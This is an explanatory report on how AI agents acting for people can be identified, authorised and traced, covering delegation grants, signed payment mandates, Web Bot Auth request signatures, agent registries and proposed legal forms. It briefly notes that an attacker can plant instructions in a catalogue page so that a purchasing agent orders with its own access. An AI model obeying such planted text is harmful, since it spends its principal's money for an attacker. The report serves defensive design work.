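Suppose a box of seals costs $30. The mistaken order for forty boxes comes to $1,200, which exceeds the spending cap, so the supplier's software rejects it before production starts. At $12 a box, the same order would cost $480 and go through. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from misreading a catalogue, so the storekeeper should probably limit the quantity as well.

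The limits have to be exact enough for ordinary software to enforce. The supplier's computer can't apply an instruction like "Keep us stocked, but nothing extravagant," though an employee could. South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn such instructions into precise rules, which the storekeeper then corrects and approves. They admit that the model may get a rule wrong and that she may miss the error. People who get too many approval requests also tend to approve them without reading them carefully.

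The paper treats limits on what an agent can access, such as particular accounts or files, as more reliable than descriptions of its task. An attacker who tricks a purchasing agent still can't make it pay from an account it has no access to.

A sub-agent should get a smaller grant than the agent that starts it. The purchasing agent might start a sub-agent to fill the basket and allow it to buy one box of seals for at most $50 before noon today. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, requires that no grant in a delegation chain exceed the one above it. The supplier would have to check that the storekeeper authorised the agent, that the agent authorised the sub-agent, and that the sub-agent's limits fall within the agent's.

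This rule doesn't limit total spending. If the storekeeper had allowed $500 altogether, the agent could give ten sub-agents $500 each, and every grant would satisfy the rule. Somebody would have to keep a running count, and a supplier can't do that because it sees only its own orders.

If the sub-agent belongs to another company with its own names for accounts and files, South and colleagues propose that it send back, for approval, its own precise version of the limits, and later send a receipt for what it did.

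### What the supplier could prove

If the pump firm denied placing an order, the supplier could produce the storekeeper's signed grant and show that it was in force at the time. The grant proves only that the agent had permission to order, so the supplier would also want the order signed with the agent's key. The signed grant and signed order together would be far better evidence than a company name typed into a form.

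They still wouldn't prove that the storekeeper wanted forty boxes or that nobody had tricked the agent. They also wouldn't prove that she had authority to spend the firm's money, unless the provider had checked her position there.

The law might hold the firm to the order anyway. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a representative's actions can bind a person or company if an outsider would reasonably believe the representative had permission. How this applies to AI agents isn't settled, but South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. A written limit may protect the firm too, because a supplier that received a $500 cap could hardly claim it believed the agent could spend $1,200.

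The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, gives the supplier another reason to check spending caps. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A supplier that agreed to check spending caps but didn't might therefore be unable to hold the buyer to a mistaken order for 4,000 seals.

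### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to individual purchases. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed statements, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, with conditions for a future purchase, or closed, for one final basket. An earlier version, which PayPal described to developers, had cart, intent and payment mandates instead.

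Suppose the storekeeper wants the agent to buy seals by card while she is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, she first signs two open mandates, one allowing the purchase of one box of a certain seal and the other allowing a payment of up to $500. She signs them on a screen that runs on ordinary code, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a stranger who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

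The agent then fills a basket, and the supplier signs a description of it. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of that description. The supplier checks the basket against the storekeeper's conditions, and the company holding her card details checks the payment. An order for forty boxes would fail because she allowed only one.

The most useful addition to South and colleagues' design is the supplier's signature on the basket. In a dispute over what the supplier had offered, both sides would have a signed copy that neither could alter without detection. It would show whether the checkout listed forty seals or forty boxes of a hundred, but not what the agent had read earlier on the catalogue page.

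The current version of AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, or the details of how to resolve a dispute and how long to keep the evidence. A shop may also accept an open mandate signed by an approved agent company instead of by the user, in which case the evidence leads to that company first.

The rule against using one open mandate for several purchases is also weak, because it relies on the agent to comply. The agent mustn't present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. Since the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker, someone else should probably track the mandate's use, and the company holding the card details seems best placed to do it.

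### Where the standards stand

In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agents. It started from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments. A second group, on how users delegate to agents, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and a vice-chair from Amazon. Disputes like the one over Comet would be easier to settle if shops and agent developers agreed on a way for agents to identify themselves.

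Most of these proposals extend login systems that are a poor fit for agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and authority passes only once, from a user to one piece of software. Developers who use it unchanged often let the agent reuse the person's own token. The supplier's records would then show the storekeeper placing the order herself. The review found no standard ready for everyday use that lets every service in a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who first gave it.

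The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also working on agent identity and authorisation. The subject came up repeatedly at the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, described the meeting in the blog post *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). The group responsible for OAuth held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on how programs identify themselves across different systems. They discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, a question Chan and his co-authors also faced.

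Another session, on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was more relevant to the seal supplier's problem. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF generally uses to find out whether a subject deserves a working group, so a finished standard for tracing delegation between agents is probably some way off.

### A formal model of authority

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give the idea of delegated authority a mathematical form. They start from a problem raised in a 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect: an agent has no body or legal personhood to anchor its identity. Their substitute combines a hash of the agent's model, measurements of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a record of who owns it and what they allow it to do. In slightly simplified notation, their rule for authority is:

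Authorised(u, x, p, t) ⇔ Owns(u, x) ∧ Delegated(u, x, p, t₁, t₂) ∧ t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ ∧ ¬Revoked(u, x, p, t)

Under one proposal, an agent may take an action for a user only if the user owns the agent, has delegated that action to it for a period that includes the current time, and has not revoked the grant. A blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, would check these conditions and block any action that failed.

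Revocation takes time, so they add a delay. In their worked example, Alice's trading agent has submitted a $50,000 trade. Large trades must wait for 64 blocks of the ledger, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation needs about 20 blocks to become final. Alice revokes the agent's authority after five blocks, well before the trade can go through. By the same arithmetic, she had about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to notice the problem and revoke in time. A seal supplier could easily accept this delay before cutting rubber, but many traders couldn't.

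Behaviour is the least convincing part of the model. It is meant to detect secret swaps of the agent's underlying AI model. In the example, the agent's response time normally averages 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and an alarm goes off if it moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A reading of 280 triggers the alarm, but a swap that added only 30 milliseconds would not.

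The check provably detects a swap that changes some measured behaviour by more than the permitted amount. The proof doesn't establish how often real swaps do this, and the paper includes no experiments, so it isn't clear how many real swaps the check would catch or how often a slow network would set it off.

The authors also note that their system can show who is liable but can't make them pay, except from money they deposited in advance. It can identify the liable party only if somebody has verified the owner, since people can create their own identifiers.

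### Stolen keys

None of these systems can distinguish the purchasing agent from a thief who has copied its private key, so the pump firm might have to explain why it shouldn't pay for the thief's orders. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves. It recommends that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

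Limits and expiry dates make theft less damaging. Someone who steals the agent's key on Thursday can place orders of up to $500 each until Friday evening, unless the storekeeper notices and revokes the grant first. A cap on total spending would help more, since the per-order limit in this example doesn't stop the thief from placing twenty orders. Shorter grants are safer still, but they require more approvals, which people may stop reading.

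Another defence is to keep the credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* describes a vault that stores the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, which the owner can cancel. Someone who copies the agent's files then gets no usable credentials. But the vault doesn't stop an attacker who plants instructions in a catalogue page, because the agent will use its own access to place the order for them.

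### Linking a person's errands

Flanagan is more worried about what honest agents will reveal. Websites already track people, but an agent's requests may also reveal what someone is trying to do and under what constraints. Her example is a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information, but if the person's agents can be linked across services, someone may be able to piece together the rest.

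Her concern applies even to an identifier that contains no name. If a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruiter all deal with "assistant-4:91c2", they can combine their records, and one delivery address is enough to identify the agent's user. Chan and colleagues recognise this risk and add that advertisers or political campaigners could target long-running agents to influence the people who rely on them.

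Using OpenID Connect for agents could create another record of people's activities, because the login provider would see which services an agent visits, as South and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is to give the agent a different identifier at each service. Another is a credential that the user stores and shows directly to a service, disclosing only the necessary facts. A pharmacy could then confirm that the agent may collect a prescription without learning which recruiter it had contacted.

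However, separate identifiers would undermine one of the main reasons for having agent IDs. If an abusive agent has a different number on every website, the websites can't warn one another about it or compile its incident history. The login provider could still match the numbers, and a court could order it to do so for a serious complaint. That would have been enough for Shambaugh, who needed a name after a single incident. It would be much less useful against an agent that causes minor trouble on a thousand websites, because none of them would go to court over it.

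The pump firm has less to lose from being identified than a private person does. It wants the supplier to know its name so that the seals and the invoice go to the right address. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and this should be the default for most personal errands.

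## Signed web requests

Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their user-agent string and IP address. But Comet used the same user-agent string as Chrome, and an IP address often identifies only a cloud company. Web Bot Auth is a newer method that adds a digital signature to each request an agent sends.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. Major works at Google, and Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers pages for other companies' websites and filters their traffic. Their main aim is to let a website recognize a party it has dealt with before, even if the two have never made any arrangement.

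### One order for rubber seals

Suppose the pump firm's purchasing agent visits websites through a hosted browser, which runs on the computers of a company with the domain cloudbrowser.example. The agent fills in the order form at seals.example, the supplier's website. Before the order goes out, the browser company's software copies certain parts of the request into a short block of text and signs it with the company's private key. The format comes from a general standard called HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth makes some parts compulsory and leaves others to the signer:

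| Signed part | In the seal order | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | seals.example | Yes |
| Signer's address | cloudbrowser.example | Yes |
| Creation time | Thursday, 10:00 | Yes |
| Expiry time | Thursday, 10:05 | Yes |
| Key identifier | A code computed from the signer's public key | Yes |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Yes |
| Type of request | Submitting a form | No |
| Page | The checkout page | No |
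| Hash of the contents | A code computed from the completed order form | No |

The request reaches the supplier with three extra headers, which are lines of information sent with it. One contains the signature. Another lists the signed parts, the two times, the key identifier and the tag. The third, Signature-Agent, contains the signer's address.

The supplier's server fetches the key directory from that address. The directory is a file of public keys that the browser company keeps at a standard location on its domain. The server picks the key that matches the identifier and confirms that the signature hasn't expired. Then it rebuilds the block of text from the request it received and uses the key to check the signature against that text. The server can save the directory to avoid fetching it for every request.

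The server must also record which domain each key came from. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key on his own domain, have the supplier save it on his first visit, and later sign with the same key but put cloudbrowser.example in the header. A server that searched its saved keys by identifier alone would find his key, accept the signature and attribute his requests to the browser company. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and the key together.

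### Copied requests and changed orders

Someone who copies a signed request might try to send it again. Encryption hides the request from most strangers, but it could still leak from a server's logs. The copy won't work at another shop, because the signature covers the supplier's domain, and it won't work at the supplier's after the signature expires at 10:05. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, but 24 hours still gives a thief a long time to place orders.

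Until then, a signature that covers only the compulsory parts is valid for any page of the supplier's website and any order form. Also signing the page and the type of request limits what a thief can do with the signature. To stop a thief from resending an exact copy of the request, the signer can add a nonce, a random value used only once. The website keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and rejects repeats. Web Bot Auth doesn't require nonces, and a website with many servers would need every server to share one list.

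The hash of the contents matters more if the pump firm disputes the order. Without it, the signature doesn't cover the words "forty boxes" and is no evidence of the quantity. The supplier could attach the same signature to an order for four hundred boxes and it would still pass the check. Meunier and Major left the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory hash would make agents hold each upload in memory before sending it. A shop that takes orders from agents should probably require the hash, which it can do because the method lets a website refuse a request and ask for a fuller signature.

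The supplier should also save the key directory with the order. Signers replace their keys and delete the old ones, so three months later the directory may no longer contain the key that signed the order. The browser company could then deny the key was ever its own. The draft has no public log of keys, like those for website certificates, that could settle the dispute.

### What a valid signature proves

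If the check succeeds, the supplier knows that somebody with a key from cloudbrowser.example's directory signed the listed parts. According to Meunier and Major, the supplier doesn't learn who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also doesn't prove that an AI model was involved, since *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity.

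A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, then move to a new domain when websites block the first. A signing domain therefore restrains only an owner who would lose something by abandoning it. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent such abuse, because they designed the method for honest visitors who want websites to recognise them.

A missing signature reveals even less. Most web requests have none, including those of people shopping for themselves.

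Another weakness is that the private key can be stolen. The browser company can delete the stolen key from its directory, but a website that has saved a copy of the directory will accept the key until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The protocol gives the company no quicker way to warn websites.

### The trail usually ends at the agent company

As is usual, the signature on the seal order identifies the browser company, not the pump firm. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Web Bot Auth identifies the company operating a bot but not the user who authorised it.

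The supplier is still better off than it was with an IP address, because it now knows which company's logs to ask about. It can also quote the signature, which should make the session easier to find if the company kept its logs.

A separate key for each customer would make the responsible party quicker to find. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, adopted Web Bot Auth with one key for the whole service and planned to move to customer-specific keys. With those keys, the supplier could tell one customer's agents from another's, but it wouldn't know the customer's name unless AgentCore disclosed it or the customer published the key on its own domain. Cloudflare notes that the method doesn't identify individual users.

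A request can also have two signatures. The pump firm could sign the order with a key from its own domain, and the browser company could add a signature that covers the firm's. The supplier would then have evidence linking the order directly to the firm. But Meunier and Major caution that the second signature shows only that the browser company forwarded a request the firm had signed. Showing that the firm authorised the browser company to act for it would require a delegation credential.

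Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a private individual, because websites could use it to track that person. They prefer keys that represent a company or a role. The trail therefore ends at a company partly by design, and a court might have to order that company to name its customer.

Other systems try to link an agent directly to its user. Akamai, a rival of Cloudflare, describes Know Your Agent, a protocol from the company Skyfire that connects an agent to a verified organisation or user. An article in Tech Policy Press favours x402, a payment protocol in which the user's digital wallet signs for each purchase. x402 had handled more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. The article's claim that this identifies the specific user seems too strong, since people can create wallets without giving a name.

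### How many agents identify themselves

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on 14 May 2025. The IETF posted the first version from its Web Bot Auth working group on 1 September 2026. That version is still a draft and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

In late August 2025, before a standard was finished, Cloudflare started a programme for "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first four partners: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the hosted browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also included its own hosted browser.

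On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the programme into a larger one, described in its *Verified bots*. Members must identify themselves, either by a Web Bot Auth signature or by an older method such as a published list of IP addresses. They must also behave well, for example by obeying robots.txt and sending requests at a reasonable rate. Cloudflare labels a bot "Direct" if one operator controls it and "Intermediary" if many different users do. The pump firm's hosted browser would be an intermediary, and Cloudflare warns that a website may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting everyone who uses the service. Cloudflare is experimenting with forwarding information about the user to the website.

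*BotBase for Operators*, an August 2026 Cloudflare post by Laxman, reports that the number of new bots submitted each year has risen about sevenfold since 2023. Cloudflare now checks most submissions automatically.

But few leading agents were signing their requests at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined thirty widely used agents as of 31 December:

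- ChatGPT agent was the only one that signed its requests.
- Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses that a website could check.
- Six used Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses, so their visits resembled a person's.
- Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and companies' replies rather than testing the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even though their documentation doesn't mention it. The count is also almost a year old. Still, some developers don't want websites to recognise their agents. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

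### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Shops have a stronger reason than most websites to let agents in, because agents bring orders. On 14 October 2025 Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth. Developers register their agents with Visa, which publishes the public keys in its directory. A shop can then tell from a valid signature that Visa has approved the agent, whereas an ordinary Web Bot Auth signature only links the agent to a domain that anyone could have registered.

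The protocol is also stricter about copied requests. Lohe and Allen write in *Securing agentic commerce* that every signature must include a nonce and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Their example signature lasts an hour. A shop can leave the checks to Cloudflare, which worked with Visa on the protocol. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same method, and American Express plans to build on it.

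Card networks can also link an agent's purchase to a cardholder, whose identity a bank has normally checked. That gives the shop a much better trail than a signing domain does. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a software vendor's newsletter and a weak source for a rule this important, reports that Visa's rules hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made them personally. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* finds that in disputes beyond simple fraud, the division of losses between the shop, the card issuer and the agent company is largely unsettled.

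The seal supplier would have gained little from the link to a cardholder, because the pump firm's agent ordered on thirty days' credit. Businesses often buy from each other this way, with no card company backing the order.

### Content-delivery companies as gatekeepers

Any website can check signatures itself, but many will leave this to the company that already filters their traffic. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects that Cloudflare's design makes Cloudflare both the judge of agents and the route by which they reach websites. He thinks this suits Cloudflare's business better than it suits an open web.

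Cloudflare can remove a listed agent that breaks its rules, and after repeated violations it may revoke the status of every bot the same organisation runs. This could make it much harder for a small developer to reach websites. Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest, because it runs a hosted browser that competes with some of the companies it assesses. The owner of an American certification mark could lose the mark over such a conflict.

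Cloudflare responds that others can keep lists too, and has proposed an open registry format that lets anyone publish a list of signers for websites to import. Laxman adds that each site owner ultimately decides which traffic to allow, and rejected applicants can now see the reason and try again.

This is right about the technology, since nothing in the IETF draft requires a website to use Cloudflare. It is less convincing about what website owners will do. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced new defaults for AI traffic from 15 September 2026, and many people never change a default setting, so whoever chooses the defaults decides for those owners. But the same power could help with tracing. A browser company that risks losing access to thousands of websites because of one abusive customer has a good reason to find out who its customers are.

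### Intent as well as identity

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built will identify a website's visitors but not establish whether the site should let them in. Prosopo (2026), which sells bot detection and so has an interest in the argument, gives the examples of a verified agent that copies a shop's whole catalogue too fast, works for a user with bad intentions or has its credentials stolen.

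Some companies have encouraged websites to expect signatures to prove more than they can. Browserbase said that Web Bot Auth would let it vouch cryptographically for its customers' good intentions. A signature can prove that Browserbase vouched for a customer, but Browserbase would need another way to learn the customer's intentions.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that agents declare their purpose in a separate header, choosing from personal use, search, training, commercial use and research. An agent could lie even in a signed declaration, but the website could then show the declaration as evidence to the company that signed it, and the company could close the customer's account.

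These categories are too broad to have prevented the mistake over the seals, because "commercial" applies equally to an order for forty seals and an order for forty boxes. If the agent had sent a more specific statement with its order, such as "forty seals needed", the supplier's software could have detected that forty boxes contain 4,000 seals and asked the pump firm to confirm.

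## Registries of agents

With Web Bot Auth, an agent company publishes its keys on its own website, so nobody else has to keep a record of them. A registry is a list that somebody maintains so that others can look up an identifier and find facts such as the agent's keys, status or operator. The main registries for agents differ in whether the identifier leads to a domain name, a registered company or only a cryptocurrency wallet.

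### Registering the purchasing agent

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on DNS, the system that turns domain names into computers' numerical addresses. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS. It adopted the project on 10 November with eleven supporting organisations and a seven-document specification, according to 3BL's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). The project's page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts.

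Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft from April. Suppose the pump firm owns the domain pumps.example and wants to register version 2.3.0 of its purchasing agent:

1. The firm sends a request to a registration authority, the organisation that accepts registrations. The request contains the agent's domain, partsbuyer.pumps.example, its version number and at least one address for contacting it.
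2. The authority asks the firm to put a random code in the domain's DNS settings or on its website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The authority obtains two certificates. One covers the domain, as for any website. The other covers the agent's versioned name, ans://v2.3.0.partsbuyer.pumps.example, and comes from a private certificate authority, because public ones may not certify names of this kind.
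4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a public log, which makes tampering visible in the same way as the logs for website certificates.
5. The firm adds DNS records that direct anyone who looks up the agent to its log entry.

When the agent connects to the supplier's website, it presents the second certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The supplier's server checks who issued the certificate and can look in the log to see whether the registration is still current. Counterparties choose how much to check, so the supplier might skip the log when the agent orders one box of seals but check it when the agent orders forty.

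The ANS log fills a gap in Web Bot Auth, where a company can delete an old key and later deny ever having owned it. It keeps a fingerprint of each certificate, so the supplier could show three months later which certificate belonged to the agent on the day of the order. But the check at connection time proves the agent's identity only to the supplier's server and leaves no evidence that would convince a court. To provide such evidence, the agent would also have to sign the order.

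Any change to the agent's software, even a one-line fix, requires a new version and a new registration. When the firm retires a version, it asks the authority to revoke the registration. The authority records the revocation in the log, and the draft's target is for the certificate to show as revoked within five minutes, compared with a day's wait for websites to discard a saved key. The authority must also revoke a registration if it detects that someone else has taken control of the domain. But it doesn't judge how agents behave, so the supplier couldn't have the agent's registration revoked over a bad order.

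### What a domain name leads to

Courtney and colleagues motivate their design with the example of an attacker who registers a domain that resembles a real supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it. But the minimum ANS registration, like an ordinary certificate, requires only control of a domain, so the attacker could register the fake agent too. The log might still help a cautious buyer, who could see that the agent was first registered only recently.

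The public often can't find out who registered a domain. Registrars, the companies that sell domains, keep their customers' contact details, but public lookups have mostly hidden them since European privacy rules took effect in 2018. Many registrars also offer to list a proxy company in the customer's place. Registrars generally have to verify only an email address or a telephone number, which is little more than GitHub requires for a machine account. MJ Rathbun's operator could have registered the agent with ANS and remained anonymous, but Shambaugh would at least have known which registrar to name in a request for a court order.

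The draft allows but does not require stronger evidence, such as a certificate that names a verified organisation. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes that ANS lets every business verify who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. His claim goes further than the April draft, under which a business could verify who controls the domain and which version they declared. If the pump firm changed the agent's instructions without registering a new version, the log would not show the change. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work.

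GoDaddy contributed to ANS and is one of the largest sellers of domains, so it benefits if every operator needs a domain. A firm can put many agents under a domain it already owns, which limits the extra sales. But GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* also says that domain checks are automatic for domains held with GoDaddy, while customers of other registrars have an extra step. The design lets any organisation run a registration authority, which would restrain GoDaddy if competitors appeared. The draft also warns that one company might run both the authority and the log, and could then forge entries without an independent check. Its main remedy is to publish regular summaries of the log on a separate ledger.

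DNSid, a rival system with similar commercial roots, ties an agent's lasting identity to an existing domain. It comes from Innovation Labs, which belongs to Identity Digital, a company that runs domain-name registries. Identity Digital (2026) launched DNSid in April 2026 and compares it to a birth certificate that links each agent to a verifiable owner. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the basic protocol that connects the internet's networks, left Google in July 2026 and joined Innovation Labs' advisory council, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*. Identity Digital has submitted the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but anyone can submit a draft there, so this doesn't show that the group supports it. DNSid will have the same weakness as ANS unless somebody checks who owns the domain.

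### A number for the company itself

An ANS registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for an organisation. Governments backed the LEI system after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which companies were exposed to Lehman Brothers. An approved issuer checks the organisation against official records, and anyone can look up its legal name, address and registration number in a free database. The code would distinguish the two companies named Stripe, which the name in a certificate did not.

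A fraudster can copy the pump firm's LEI from the database as easily as its name. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, therefore adds signed credentials. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, authorises certain companies to issue them. An issuer checks the identity of the pump firm's authorised representatives and gives the firm a credential. The representatives can then approve credentials for named people in particular roles, such as a purchasing manager.

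If the purchasing manager signs a grant of authority to the agent, the supplier's software can follow the signatures from the agent to the manager, then to the firm and then to GLEIF. McConvey (2026) reported in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that GLEIF had published a paper on using this method for payments by agents.

This gives the supplier much better evidence than a domain does, because it identifies a company the supplier can bill and the person who gave the agent its authority. It also fits South and colleagues' delegation tokens, which need somebody to vouch that the storekeeper may spend the firm's money. But LEIs are for organisations and people acting in business, so someone running an agent as a hobby would normally have none. The vLEI would therefore help with the seal order but would be almost no help in Shambaugh's case.

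### ERC-8004 and its empty entries

ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It does not require a domain or a company. Each agent's entry is a transferable token held in a wallet, an account controlled by a private key. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it. Clients can leave ratings in a second registry, and a third is meant for independent checks of agents' work.

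For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

| Blockchain | Entries | Entries with no link to a file | Entries with a valid file and a declared service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes |
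|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% | 73.5% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% | 59.2% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% | 90.6% |

By these figures, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 entries declared a service, and a declared service may not work. Many entries were also near copies. Almost 99,000 had a usable description, but there were only 14,530 different descriptions, and the 50 most common accounted for 77% of those entries. Some of the repetition is innocent, because platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. One platform, Nookplot, appears to have registered 6,975 agents and transferred all but 66 of them.

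*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 registry entries on Ethereum, all of which appeared within eight hours on 29 January. Only 72 led to a file that Liu's software could read, and ten wallets held just over half of the entries. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little activity. The number of registered agents is therefore almost useless as a measure of how many agents people can trace.

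The ratings are even less reliable. The software stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another wallet and rate it from there. The median cost of doing this was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. After Xiong and colleagues removed the reviewers they had flagged, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left.

The ratings also have no fixed scale, so a single extreme one can outweigh the rest. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating v that moves the average to a target t is:

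v = (n + 1)t − nm

An agent with nine ratings averaging 90 would drop to an average of 10 after a single rating of −710. ERC-8004's designers warn against averaging every rating and expect people to choose which reviewers to count. This is sensible, but the seal supplier would have to know which reviewers to trust, and the services meant to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

Even if the ratings were honest, the supplier could trace the agent only to an anonymous wallet. Since the token is transferable, a fraudster could also buy an entry with a good record. A court might find the owner if the wallet had been used with a cryptocurrency exchange that verifies its customers' identities, but the registry itself doesn't link the wallet to its owner.

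### A legal duty to register

Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to prefer registered agents once there is a good registry, but they don't think this preference will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check whether the AI was registered. Agents may present false credentials. A money launderer and his customer may both want anonymity, and an honest shop may avoid checking so that nobody can blame it for what it didn't know.

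One proposal is a new type of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and its public keys, and each action in the A-corp's name would need a signature from one of those keys or from a more limited credential derived from them. The registry could also publish limits on an agent's authority, so that a supplier could check whether a particular agent may commit the A-corp to $1,200.

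The proposal makes counting individual agents less important. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the slow internet connection, all seventeen copies of the assistant would have credentials from one A-corp, and investigators would need to find only that A-corp. Arbel and colleagues predict that each A-corp would come to act like a single agent with stable goals, because an AI manager that gave spending power to an AI with different goals would lose money, and badly run A-corps would go out of business. They base this on economic reasoning and a comparison with ordinary firms, but managers of ordinary firms often pursue their own interests for years before anything goes wrong. Tracing an action to an owner is a simpler task and doesn't depend on this prediction.

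The law would require agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and would require the businesses they deal with to check those credentials. A supplier that skipped the check might share liability for any resulting harm. A milder version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested in it. This limit would encourage people to register, but it could leave a victim who knows whom to sue without compensation. If MJ Rathbun had belonged to an A-corp with $200 in its account, Shambaugh could have sued it and recovered very little. Arbel and colleagues say that courts can already make owners pay personally if they leave a company with too little money or use it for fraud, and that lawmakers could remove the limit later.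 Requiring A-corps to carry insurance would probably help strangers more, since they can't inspect an A-corp's finances before it harms them.

Arbel and colleagues don't make clear how much of this the public would see. They compare the system to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and investigators can get the cardholder's name, but elsewhere they describe A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans. The card model is much safer for someone whose assistant runs private errands.

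*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a different legal form. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registered agent is a legal object, and its registration ties it to at least one identified legal person, either a human or an organisation. The agent is therefore more like a registered ship than a company. Machine-readable legal terms would accompany the agent, and software would check each of its actions against them. If the pump firm's terms forbade orders above $500, the software could refuse the order for forty boxes before it reached the supplier.

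This avoids putting a thinly funded A-corp between the victim and the person who deployed the agent. But naming the responsible person doesn't settle when that person must pay. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, which would make them pay even if they had been careful. They argue that strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless deployers had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They also say the architecture still needs to be tested in practice.

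### Remote ID for drones

The United States already has a compulsory system of this kind for drones. Since September 2023, most drones that require registration with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have also had to broadcast a signal called Remote ID during flight. The FAA delayed enforcing the rule until March 2024, partly because add-on broadcast devices were hard to get.

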